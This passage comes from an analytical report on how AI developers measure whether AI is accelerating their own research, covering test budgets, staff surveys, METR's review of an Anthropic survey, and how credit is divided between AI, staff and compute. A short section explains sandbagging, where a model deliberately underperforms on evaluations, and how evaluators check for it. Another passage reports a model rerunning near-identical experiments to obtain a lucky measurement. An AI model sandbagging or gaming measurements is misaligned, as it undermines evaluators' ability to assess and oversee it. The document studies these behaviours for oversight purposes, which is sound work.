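| Small | 19.8 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| Medium | 21.2 | 23.3 | 26.9 |
| Large | 22.7 | 25.7 | 30.9 |

The model fails in three of these nine cases and passes in six. A developer could publish any of the nine results with an accurate description of the method, and the number would be true.

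Averaging is the right choice if the question is whether staff can rely on the model without checking its work. Taking the best attempt is better when an automatic test can identify the correct answer, as it often can in programming. Anthropic's threshold required the model to complete such tasks "reliably", which is a good argument for averaging. The result mattered little here because Anthropic also used other tests and a staff survey. On a broader suite of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124. A score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out that the model had reached its threshold for automating entry-level research. With slightly weaker elicitation, the model could also have scored below that cutoff.

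### Test conditions and everyday use

Developers' staff seldom use a model the way evaluators run it in tests. In a typical test, the agent works alone until it submits an answer or runs out of tokens. METR notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it proceeds. METR (2026) reports that seven of its technical staff produced 5,305 Claude Code transcripts in January 2026, about 24 per person per day. A researcher who corrects a bad plan after ten minutes can get useful work from a model that would have failed the task alone. Some Anthropic staff said Opus 4.6 had finished week-long tasks in less than a day with some human help.

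Budgets can differ too. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, agents spend at most a few dollars per run. As joelbkr notes, the benchmark's author estimates that a person would probably need a few hours per task, which would cost hundreds of dollars in labour. A developer that would pay a researcher for a week's work has good reason to spend as much on an agent that can do it. In a demanding test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens, 400 times the cap in AISI's earlier hacking tests.

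Outsiders may also be testing a weaker model than the developer's staff use. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* states that Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. The limit may be a sensible safeguard, but a poor result from the restricted model is weak evidence about what Anthropic's researchers can do with an unrestricted one.

### What policies and the EU Code require

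The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "relatively vague" about how. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. As Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, companies that sign the Code must test their models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match the resources of likely misusers as well as the model's expected use. The listed methods include extra computing during the test, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) allows a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

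"State of the art" is easier to apply to a testing method than to a token budget. A company could use the best scaffold available but stop after 2.5 million tokens, a limit that AISI used until recently and now considers too low. It could cite published practice to justify its limit, but on SWE-Bench Pro the largest usual budget is 34 times the smallest. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company policy written to follow the Code might look like, but METR states that it does not consider the example state-of-the-art.

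Companies have often used an outside attacker as the standard in their policies. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic asked evaluators to consider what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. This standard suits weapons or hacking, but for AI research the most capable user is the developer, which has more chips and better tools than almost any attacker. The Code's reference to expected use could cover the developer's own use, if a company counts its researchers among the users. A company that considered only its customers could defend a much smaller budget.

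*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends proper elicitation and adequate resources. But it describes emerging practice and sets no minimum for attempts, tokens or staff time.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A low score can also come from sandbagging, when the model deliberately does worse than it could. Evaluators can usually correct poor elicitation with more tokens, better tools or further attempts, but these may not help if the model is trying to fail. Evaluators then have to look for signs of sandbagging in its reasoning, or train it further on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. They also have to rule out refusals, which can lower a score without any attempt to deceive. Anthropic monitored for this in its hacking tests of Opus 4.6 and found no loss of performance.

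The distinction also affects who is responsible for a low figure. If a developer tests hard and finds no sign of sandbagging, it has not understated the figure by the standard of a neutral analyst, who would have been misled by the same evidence. But if the developer stops a test while scores are still climbing, the analyst has reason to adjust the figure upward.

Outside evaluators need the developer's help with both problems. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. In its later evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR again relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and the model's expected abilities.

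### When limited effort is defensible

Thorough testing is expensive. Ten attempts at each of the 45 software problems would use 4.5 billion tokens if each attempt took 10 million. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, this would cost $22,500, equal to 150 hours of labour at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for NanoGPT work. A large AI company can easily afford this for one test, but spending as much on each of the 212 tests for which Anthropic gave METR scores would cost about $4.8 million per model. Returns also often diminish. METR (2026), a review of ways to measure ability, describes a common pattern in which each doubling of spending adds roughly the same number of points, so the last few points can cost more than all the earlier ones.

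Deadlines are a reasonable excuse for small omissions. Anthropic left out 3 of the 40 challenges in one hacking benchmark because of timing and infrastructure, but Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the rest, so the omission can hardly have affected the result. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves money without biasing the result much, provided the budget for each attempt was large enough. If the budget was too small, the estimate will be precise but too low.

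Realism is a good defence of a smaller budget when a model's users would never pay for a larger one. It is a weak defence when the threshold concerns the developer's own research pace, because the relevant budget is whatever the developer's researchers use. joelbkr suggests letting a model work until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would for the same task. METR went well past that point on NanoGPT, so there is little reason to think a larger budget would have changed the conclusion.

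A developer can check whether its budget limits affect measured acceleration without running the full set of tests at every budget. It could run its newest model and one from the baseline period on a small sample of long tasks, first at the usual budget and then at ten times that. If the newer model gains much more than the older one, tests at the usual budget understate the acceleration.

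## Staff surveys and the handling of their answers

A larger token budget does not help evaluators once a model passes their tests. Anthropic reached that point with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could do a junior researcher's job. Five of the 16 initially answered that it already could, or probably could within three months, but Anthropic's risk report gave the number as zero.

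### Why Anthropic asked its staff

The threshold Anthropic applied to Opus 4.6 required it to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Its task tests were meant to rule this out, since a model that failed them clearly could not do that work, but a pass proved little. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. On a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, it achieved a 34-fold speedup, when 4-fold was enough to pass. It failed a few others, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 66 percent of the harder checks and needed 90 percent. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that the suite could no longer rule out full automation, and retired it.

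Anthropic surveyed its staff partly because it thought that measuring AI's effect on its own research could be more efficient, and ultimately more accurate, than building another fixed set of tasks. Staff also see failures that few tests cover. They reported, for example, that Opus 4.6 could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities and did not understand the company's priorities well enough to make tradeoffs. But whoever runs a survey has to decide whom to ask, how to word the question and how to handle puzzling answers, and each choice can change the result.

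### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked whether three months of work on the model's scaffolding and tools would have a better than even chance of making it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people called this unlikely and three called it likely. Two thought the model could already fill that role.

Several of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. Some thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or estimated that it had sped up their own work very little. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

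Anthropic described all of this in the model's system card, where it called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reduced it to one table entry: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The report linked to the system card, but someone who read only the table would not have known that nearly a third of the first answers suggested otherwise.

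There were several ways to count the same replies:

| Treatment of the answers | Staff counted as saying yes |
|---|---|
| First answers, "likely" or "already possible" | 5 of 16 |
| First answers, "already possible" only | 2 of 16 |
| After follow-up, with one unclear reply counted as yes | 1 of 16 |
| After follow-up, with the unclear reply left out | 0 of 15 |
| After follow-up, with the unclear reply counted as no | 0 of 16 |

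Anthropic published the last of these in its risk report. It had not decided beforehand how many yeses would matter. It expected a model past the threshold to get many yeses from most or all parts of the company, and five out of 16 might not have been enough either. Without a number fixed in advance, nobody can tell whether the follow-up changed the outcome.

Sixteen people are also too few to represent a large research staff. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had said no, up to 17 percent of their colleagues might have said yes if asked, at 95 percent confidence. With five yeses, that share could be anywhere from 11 to 59 percent.

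Anthropic chose the survey respondents rather than sampling them at random. It had previously surveyed heavy users of its models, but this time it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It reasoned that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, though it also noted that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. Both points are fair, but the second favours surveying heavy users.

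The change makes the surveys hard to compare. According to a comment that wunan quoted, the heavy users estimated that AI had multiplied their output by a median of 2 and a mean of over 3. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the estimates ranged from 1.3 to 8, with a median of 2 and a mean of about 2.5. The estimates more likely failed to rise because Anthropic had asked different people than because a better model had given staff no more help, or even less.

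### METR's review of the survey

In May 2026, METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the part of the report that relied on this survey. Anthropic had given METR the full list of questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations. The survey's title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", showed staff what was at stake, since ASL-4 was the next level of safeguards in Anthropic's policy. The opening line described the survey as one of the company's main inputs on "ruling out or in ASL-4". The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling staff the purpose, but it thought the title and opening could make answers that ruled out ASL-4 somewhat more likely, and that the table's label could lead people to understate what the model could do. It rated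 this a minor issue.

METR considered the answer options a significant problem. The lowest probability available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people would have ticked that box whether they put the chance that the model could replace a junior colleague by May at 40 percent or at 1 percent. Anthropic could have published the same sentence in both cases, but only the 1 percent estimates would support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

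Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk, not with the 11 whose answers implied a lower one. If two of the 11 had also misread the question and would have said "likely" on reflection, nobody would have found out. The follow-up could therefore reduce the number of yeses but never increase it. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to ask about contradictory answers, but it could have applied the same test to all 16 people or asked everyone the clarified question.

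METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form. It found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, although it had seen only summaries of what they were told. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, was more suspicious of the whole exercise. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes him as seeing "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in a survey of this kind. Even if nobody felt any pressure, the one-sided check would leave errors in the other direction uncorrected.

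One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Even if that is true, the reply was not a no. In the original version of its review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It proposed a more accurate summary, in which one participant had not directly answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up. The survey had also asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic's risk report omitted the word "modest", which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

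METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, so it prepared a second version of the review without them. The other objections remained. In particular, METR doubted that staff could judge how well a model they had not used for long would perform with the best possible tools. Some staff had formed their views partly on earlier versions of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's best result on the kernel test, so an employee who knew only the standard tools could easily have underrated the model.

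METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR would probably have disagreed if it had used only the original report. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use, during which no credible report had appeared of Opus 4.6 automating a whole field. Some unpublished material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped. Most of the public evidence came after February, so the first readers of the risk report did not have it.

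Anthropic answered questions, redacted nothing and let METR say publicly that a review was under way, but it also had the right to veto publication, a right METR hopes to remove from future agreements. Anthropic did not treat the survey as a clear-cut result at the time. It wrote that it was in a "gray zone" and prepared a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

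### How far people overestimate AI's help

When staff are asked how much faster AI makes them work, rather than whether a model could replace a colleague, the best evidence suggests that they overestimate. METR measured this in a randomised trial in early 2025, the same trial Kwa used to estimate how wordy AI-written code is. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on tasks they had submitted themselves. Afterwards, they thought AI had sped them up by about 20 percent, but their tasks had taken 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval: 2 to 39 percent).

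That trial is often used as a reason to ignore what developers say about AI. The tools have since improved a great deal, and Kwa puts part of the error down to inexperience with AI, which is not a problem at Anthropic. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the first results in February:

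| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals include no change. METR calls the figures very weak evidence of how large the gain was, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it harder to recruit developers who were reluctant to give up AI.

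A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to 9 hours and the other three to 2 hours, reducing the total from 100 hours to 69. If the developer withholds those three, the trial will show a saving of 10 percent instead of 31 percent. METR therefore thinks its later estimates probably understate the speedup. Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime, so they could not reliably say how long each task had taken.

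The more AI helps, the harder it becomes to find people who will work without it, so developers and outside evaluators will probably depend on surveys for some time. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording.

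Answers about speed and value differ partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as the project diagrams that some METR staff now build. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for the pace of AI research, but that people tend to answer in terms of speed. A developer could therefore lower its figure considerably by asking about value, which is the better question.

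METR tried to check the highest answers. Seven people had given at least two estimates of tenfold or more, and METR could inspect the public work of two of them. It was confident that both had overstated the gain, at least as far as outsiders could see. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more accurate or led them to overcorrect. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

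The respondents were not a representative sample either. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, while its own staff and their contacts were far more likely to answer. Enthusiasts may have been more willing to take part, though METR paid about 70 percent of the participants, which may have drawn in some less enthusiastic people.

None of this shows that the five Anthropic employees were wrong about Opus 4.6. Someone can overestimate how much time a model saves and still underestimate what it could do with better tools. A developer that dismissed answers about replacement because "self-reports run high" would be applying evidence about time savings to a different question.

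### Choosing a discount

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains since then. In March 2026, about 130 of them answered a poll on Slack, the company's internal chat service, and the median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by four. In an October Slack poll, the average was about twelvefold.

The meaning of these numbers is not obvious. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, takes the March figure literally, to mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could work four hours for each hour that passed. Anthropic had written that it took the estimate seriously and that the estimate matched its own experience, but Redwood Research could not tell whether the company meant a claim that strong.

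The choice of average can matter as much as the wording of the question. Suppose eight of ten people report a fivefold gain and the other two, who run dozens of agents, report a fortyfold gain. The mean is 12 and the median is 5. The median better describes a typical researcher, but the mean better reflects total output if the two high estimates are accurate. A company that switched from the mean to the median between reports could make a large rise look small.

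Most analysts would discount staff estimates for overestimation, and Kwa recommends doing so for the fourfold figure. But METR knows of only one study that compared people's estimates with measured results for the same people and tasks, its own trial of 16 developers in early 2025. Even that study supports more than one correction. The developers thought AI had cut their time by about 20 percent, when they had actually taken 19 percent longer. An analyst could say that they underestimated their time by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80) or overestimated the saving by 39 percentage points. Another analyst might ignore the trial and assume that staff had reported speed instead of value, in which case METR's larger survey suggests dividing their estimates by as much as 2.1.

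| Correction | Fourfold estimate becomes | Twelvefold estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Divide by 1.5 for underestimated time | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Divide by 2.1 for speed reported as value | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Subtract 39 points from the time saved | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The last row is so low because its correction subtracts 39 percentage points from the time saved. A fourfold speedup saves 75 percent of the time and a twelvefold speedup saves 92 percent, so the corrected savings are 36 and 53 percent. This is probably the worst method for large gains, since it would reduce even an infinite speedup to a factor of about 2.6, but it follows the form in which METR reports the error. An analyst could also combine the second and third corrections, which would lower the twelvefold estimate to 3.8.

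These differences determine whether the answers imply a doubling. In Cotra's simple model, doubling the overall pace of progress takes about nine times the labour. The twelvefold estimate is above that at face value and below it after any of the corrections. Almost any neutral analyst would discount an informal poll, so a discount alone is not understatement. But a developer could divide by 1.3 and report about 9.2, or divide by 1.5 and report about 8, and there is no good evidence for preferring either divisor.

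METR recommends that developers improve their surveys by defining the gain in terms of value, surveying enough people, and asking managers or productivity specialists, who may be less biased about other people's work than individuals are about their own. Developers could also study what staff do with AI instead of asking them. METR analyzed Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff and estimated that the tool had cut the time they spent on the tasks where they used it by factors of about 1.5 to 13. It regards these figures as soft upper limits on the true gain because people choose to use AI where it helps most. This method doesn't rely on staff's memories, but analysts still have to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI.

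A company can also use the polls without settling on a discount. If staff exaggerate by the same factor every time, that factor cancels out when analysts compare one poll with the next. A reported rise from 4 to 12 is a tripling whether the true figures were 4 and 12 or 2 and 6. This only works if the company asks the same question of the same group and summarizes the answers the same way. Anthropic's March figure is a median and its October figure is an average, so the tripling could partly reflect a few very high answers.

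## Dividing credit between AI, staff and computing power

Even a perfect survey would show only how much AI helps the people who answer it. While AI was getting better at research, Anthropic was also hiring staff and adding chips, and any of these could have made its models improve faster. A doubling of the pace meets the company's threshold only if it is plausibly due in substantial part to automation. Anthropic can therefore agree that its pace has doubled and still conclude that it has not crossed the threshold, by attributing the increase to added staff or chips.

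### How Anthropic explained its faster pace in April

Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its AECI scores had begun to rise 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which of three earlier models marked the start of the faster period. Anthropic still concluded that AI had not doubled its pace, and gave four reasons.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and found that they had worked without significant help from the AI models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. Interviews are a good way to trace a single breakthrough, but they are much worse at finding small savings spread over hundreds of experiments, because few people would mention these when asked where an idea came from.

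Anthropic also pointed out that Mythos Preview could not have sped up the research that led to it, so any help from AI must have come from older models. This is a sound argument about whether Mythos Preview itself had crossed the threshold, but it matters much less for the company's overall pace, because help from any model counts towards that.

The third reason was Anthropic's estimate that the roughly fourfold productivity gain staff reported was too small to double overall progress. A doubling would take a gain about ten times larger, or around fortyfold. In Cotra's simple model, a doubling takes only nine times the labour, and in Kwa's it takes an uplift of 3.5. If a fortyfold gain doubles progress and the relationship is a simple power law, the exponent is about 0.19. The twelvefold gain that staff reported in October would then speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.6. The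 assumed exponent therefore limits how much of an acceleration AI can explain, and Kwa notes that Anthropic has not published its method.

Staff had credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When Anthropic checked, it found that each was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. Anthropic acknowledged a selection bias, since it had followed up only on positive claims. The check would have missed any advance that staff credited to a colleague when AI had done much of the work. Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 had the same weakness.

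### One gain, several correct shares

These disputes would be easier to settle if each cause added a fixed amount to the pace, but AI and staff can make each other more productive. Suppose a developer's pace depends on both in this way:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual staff** | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| **Extra staff** | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Hiring the extra staff and adopting AI has doubled the developer's pace from 1.0 to 2.0. An analyst who counts AI first credits it with the rise from 1.0 to 1.5, or 50 percent of the gain. Another analyst counts the staff first, which brings the pace to 1.2, and credits AI with the remaining 0.8, or 80 percent. Both calculations are correct, but they differ in how they assign the gain from combining AI and staff. AI alone adds 0.5 and the staff alone add 0.2, while the other 0.3 appears only when the developer has both, perhaps because each new researcher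 can direct several agents.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Here it gives AI 65 percent of the credit. Its main appeal is that it treats all causes alike, but the company's data don't show that AI and staff should each get half of the 0.3.

The Shapley value also depends on how many causes the analyst lists. Suppose the extra 0.3 requires AI, new researchers and new engineers together. If the analyst counts researchers and engineers as separate causes, the 0.3 is split three ways and AI's share falls to 60 percent. Using ratios instead of differences also changes AI's share, to 58 percent if AI is added first and 74 percent if it is added last.

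Counting AI last shows how much pace the company would lose if it gave up AI today, while counting it first shows how much AI would have helped the company with its old staff. This matters for the threshold because one of Anthropic's two baselines is the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI. If that means today's company without AI, the baseline in the example is 1.2, and a pace of 2.0 is 1.67 times as fast. The company would not have crossed the threshold, even though its pace had doubled and AI accounted for as much as 80 percent of the gain.

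If the baseline instead means the pace that the old trend predicted, it is 1.0 and the pace has doubled. This reading fits Anthropic's policy better. The stricter reading compares a company's pace with what it would be without AI, so the whole difference is due to AI by definition and the policy's separate attribution test would be redundant. In April, however, Anthropic looked for an "AI-attributable 2× acceleration", which is closer to the stricter reading. It used similar language in the system card for Claude Opus 5, where it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

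### METR's estimate of 80 percent

Brinsa reports that METR made its own estimate during its autumn study of Anthropic, judging that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. METR described this figure as subjective, with substantial uncertainty. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

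Brinsa adds that people at Anthropic disagreed about how much credit AI deserved. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Both accounts could be true, since new researchers have more ideas to try and AI makes those ideas quicker to try. Seeing more of the material Anthropic redacted might not settle the question. METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

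A subjective estimate of 80 percent does not specify an order. If METR meant that Anthropic would lose 80 percent of the gain without AI, the numbers match the example above. A company at twice its old pace would fall to 1.2 times that pace without AI, so with AI it is 1.67 times as fast as it would be otherwise. If AI's share stayed at 80 percent, the company would have to reach about 2.7 times its old pace before it was twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic could therefore accept both of METR's main findings, the doubled pace and the 80 percent, and still truthfully say that AI had not doubled its pace.

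The share of progress credited to AI also depends on the period measured. METR's 80 percent describes October 2026, but its comparison of index scores covers the whole year since October 2025. Suppose that progress was equally fast in each quarter of that year, and that AI's share of the gain rose from 20 percent to 40, 60 and then 80. AI would then account for half of the year's gain. A developer could correctly report half, but the latest quarter is more informative than the average for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement.

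### Chips for training and chips for experiments

In December, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training. A commenter replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because the claim covers only "most" of the models.

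This fits METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It doesn't show that AI was the cause, because people, AI and experiments all contribute to better algorithms. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a developer can run many more experiments without making its final training runs larger.

It is also hard to separate the contribution of algorithms from that of training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of algorithmic progress could change by close to a factor of ten if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed. Much of what analysts call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, and some new methods help more in larger training runs. Suppose a new design doubles a model's effective compute in a small run and multiplies it by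 five in a run ten times as large. A developer that moves from the small run without the design to the larger run with it gets 50 times the effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, the design accounts for 18 percent of that gain if the analyst counts it before the increase in run size and 41 percent if the analyst counts it after.

Economists divide growth among its causes using a standard procedure called growth accounting. They measure how much labour and capital have grown, weight each by its importance, and subtract the result from the growth in output. By convention they credit the remainder, the Solow residual, to technology, although it also includes data errors and the effects of unmeasured causes. Two analysts applying this method to an AI company could credit the same remainder to different causes, one to AI and the other to the ingenuity of the staff.

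The share of a speedup credited to AI depends on which other inputs the analyst subtracts. Suppose research has become twice as fast, the research staff is 1.3 times as large as the old trend would have made it, and the computing power for experiments is 1.6 times as large. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, an analyst who subtracts only the extra staff can credit 79 percent of the doubling to AI. If the analyst also subtracts the extra computing power, the share falls to 49 percent.

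*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes this kind of objection to METR's estimate. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below 50 percent after accounting for those chips. METR's finding about training compute does not resolve this objection, because a developer can expand its experiments while keeping its training runs on trend.

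But the incentive in this argument also supports a higher share for AI. If Anthropic provided the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, a company without AI would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra chips. In the numerical example, AI's share would go back to 79 percent. Tadepalli concludes that the calculation favours regulations that restrict computing power for research. Counting the chips separately makes sense for a regulator choosing what to limit, but for a threshold meant to show whether AI is driving its own improvement, it makes more sense to include the chips that AI led the company to buy in AI's effect.

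Revenue from AI makes credit even harder to divide. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated in the spring that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and noted that higher revenue lets a company buy more computing power. A company that spends its AI revenue on chips and researchers speeds up its research through AI without automating any of it. Anthropic's policy excludes increases in staff and computing power, so this kind of growth should not count towards the threshold. But a developer would struggle to say which chips it bought because revenue had grown and which it bought because its agents needed them.

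Kaplan's post also discusses a way to avoid the problem, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers would adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The limit would apply whatever had caused the progress, so a developer could not excuse itself by crediting its staff. However, pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in later reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

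### Code, research steps and spending

Developers cannot directly observe AI's share of the credit, so they often report something easier to count. The best-known example is the share of code that AI writes, which is more than 80 percent at Anthropic. This share cannot exceed 100 percent, so, like a score on a saturated test, it can barely rise once it is high. Kwa notes that Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code. Two quarters later it was eight times the old level, so output had more than tripled over a period in which AI's share of the code, already above 50 percent, could not have doubled.

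AI can also write a high share of the code while raising productivity only modestly. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Suppose engineers still write the same 100 lines by hand, and AI adds 900 lines that are each worth a tenth as much as a handwritten line. AI has then written 90 percent of the code, but the code is worth only 1.9 times as much as before.

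Another approach is to measure how much of the research AI carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists this among three measurements that the company proposes to share with the public. It covers more than code, but the result depends on what counts as one step. If a person spends an hour choosing an experiment and an agent then writes the program, launches it, fixes two crashes and draws a graph, the agent has done five of the six steps. Merging the agent's steps into one, "run the experiment", would cut its share to half.

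Counting steps also gives AI credit for work that achieves nothing. After finishing one optimisation task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. All of them would count as experiments run by AI. More generally, Redwood Research objects that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. If agents take on many minor checks that nobody used to do, their share rises even if the important work goes no faster.

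A third proxy is a company's spending on computing power compared with salaries. Finance departments record both, so the figure is harder to argue about than a count of steps. But it changes with prices as well as automation. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on research salaries and $3 billion on computing power, so that computing power is 75 percent of the total. It then spends another $150 million on computing power for agents that double what its researchers get done. Computing power's share rises only to 76 percent. If competition for staff also raises salaries by 20 percent, the share falls to 72 percent, and research appears to have become less automated.

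Counting code or steps tends to exaggerate AI's role, while a spending ratio can easily hide it. Developers could reduce their discretion over which measure to use by always reporting several proxies together, even when the results differ.

### When a person chooses the experiment

None of these proxies can show who deserves credit when a person has an idea and AI tests it. METR's interviews suggest this division of work is already common at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

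Suppose a researcher has 20 ideas but has time to test only the best three. Each of those has a 15 percent chance of working, and each of the other 17 has a 2 percent chance. Testing the best three produces 0.45 successes on average. With agents to write and run the experiments, the researcher can test all 20, which produces 0.79 successes on average, about 1.8 times as many.

AI ran all of the experiments but proposed none of the ideas, so its contribution to the successes is 100 percent if measured by experiments run and zero if measured by ideas. A third measure is what the company would lose without AI, which is the 0.34 successes from the lower-ranked ideas, or 43 percent of the total. This measure is the most useful for judging the pace of research, but it requires an estimate of how many ideas the researcher would have tested by hand. It also assumes that the company has enough chips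 for all 20 experiments.

In April, Anthropic leaned towards crediting AI for ideas rather than execution. Some of the discoveries that staff had credited to Mythos Preview turned out to be "reliable execution of a human-specified approach", and the company treated this as a reason to think AI had contributed less than it first seemed. That is reasonable for deciding whether a model can replace a researcher, but the attribution test in Anthropic's policy covers "the automation of research and/or engineering", and writing and running experiments is engineering. A developer that credits AI only for ideas the AI came up with applies a narrower test than the policy and will report a smaller AI share of the work.

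A better reason to treat execution differently is the policy's other requirement, that acceleration would probably increase further if the trend continued. An AI that only runs experiments will eventually exhaust its colleagues' good ideas, whereas one that also supplies ideas keeps adding new ones. In the example, the second batch of 17 experiments produced fewer successes than the first three, and an agent that worked ten times as fast would add nothing once it had tested every idea on the list.

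Credit is already hard to divide between AI and staff. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers considered these genuine insights and estimated, from a simplified version of the task, that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement them. They also found that the model judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, and warned that the task was unusually easy to check. A researcher who assigned the model a similar problem at work could honestly describe the result as the model's discovery or as the successful execution of a well-chosen task.

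## The 2026 dispute over whether Anthropic had reached a factor of two

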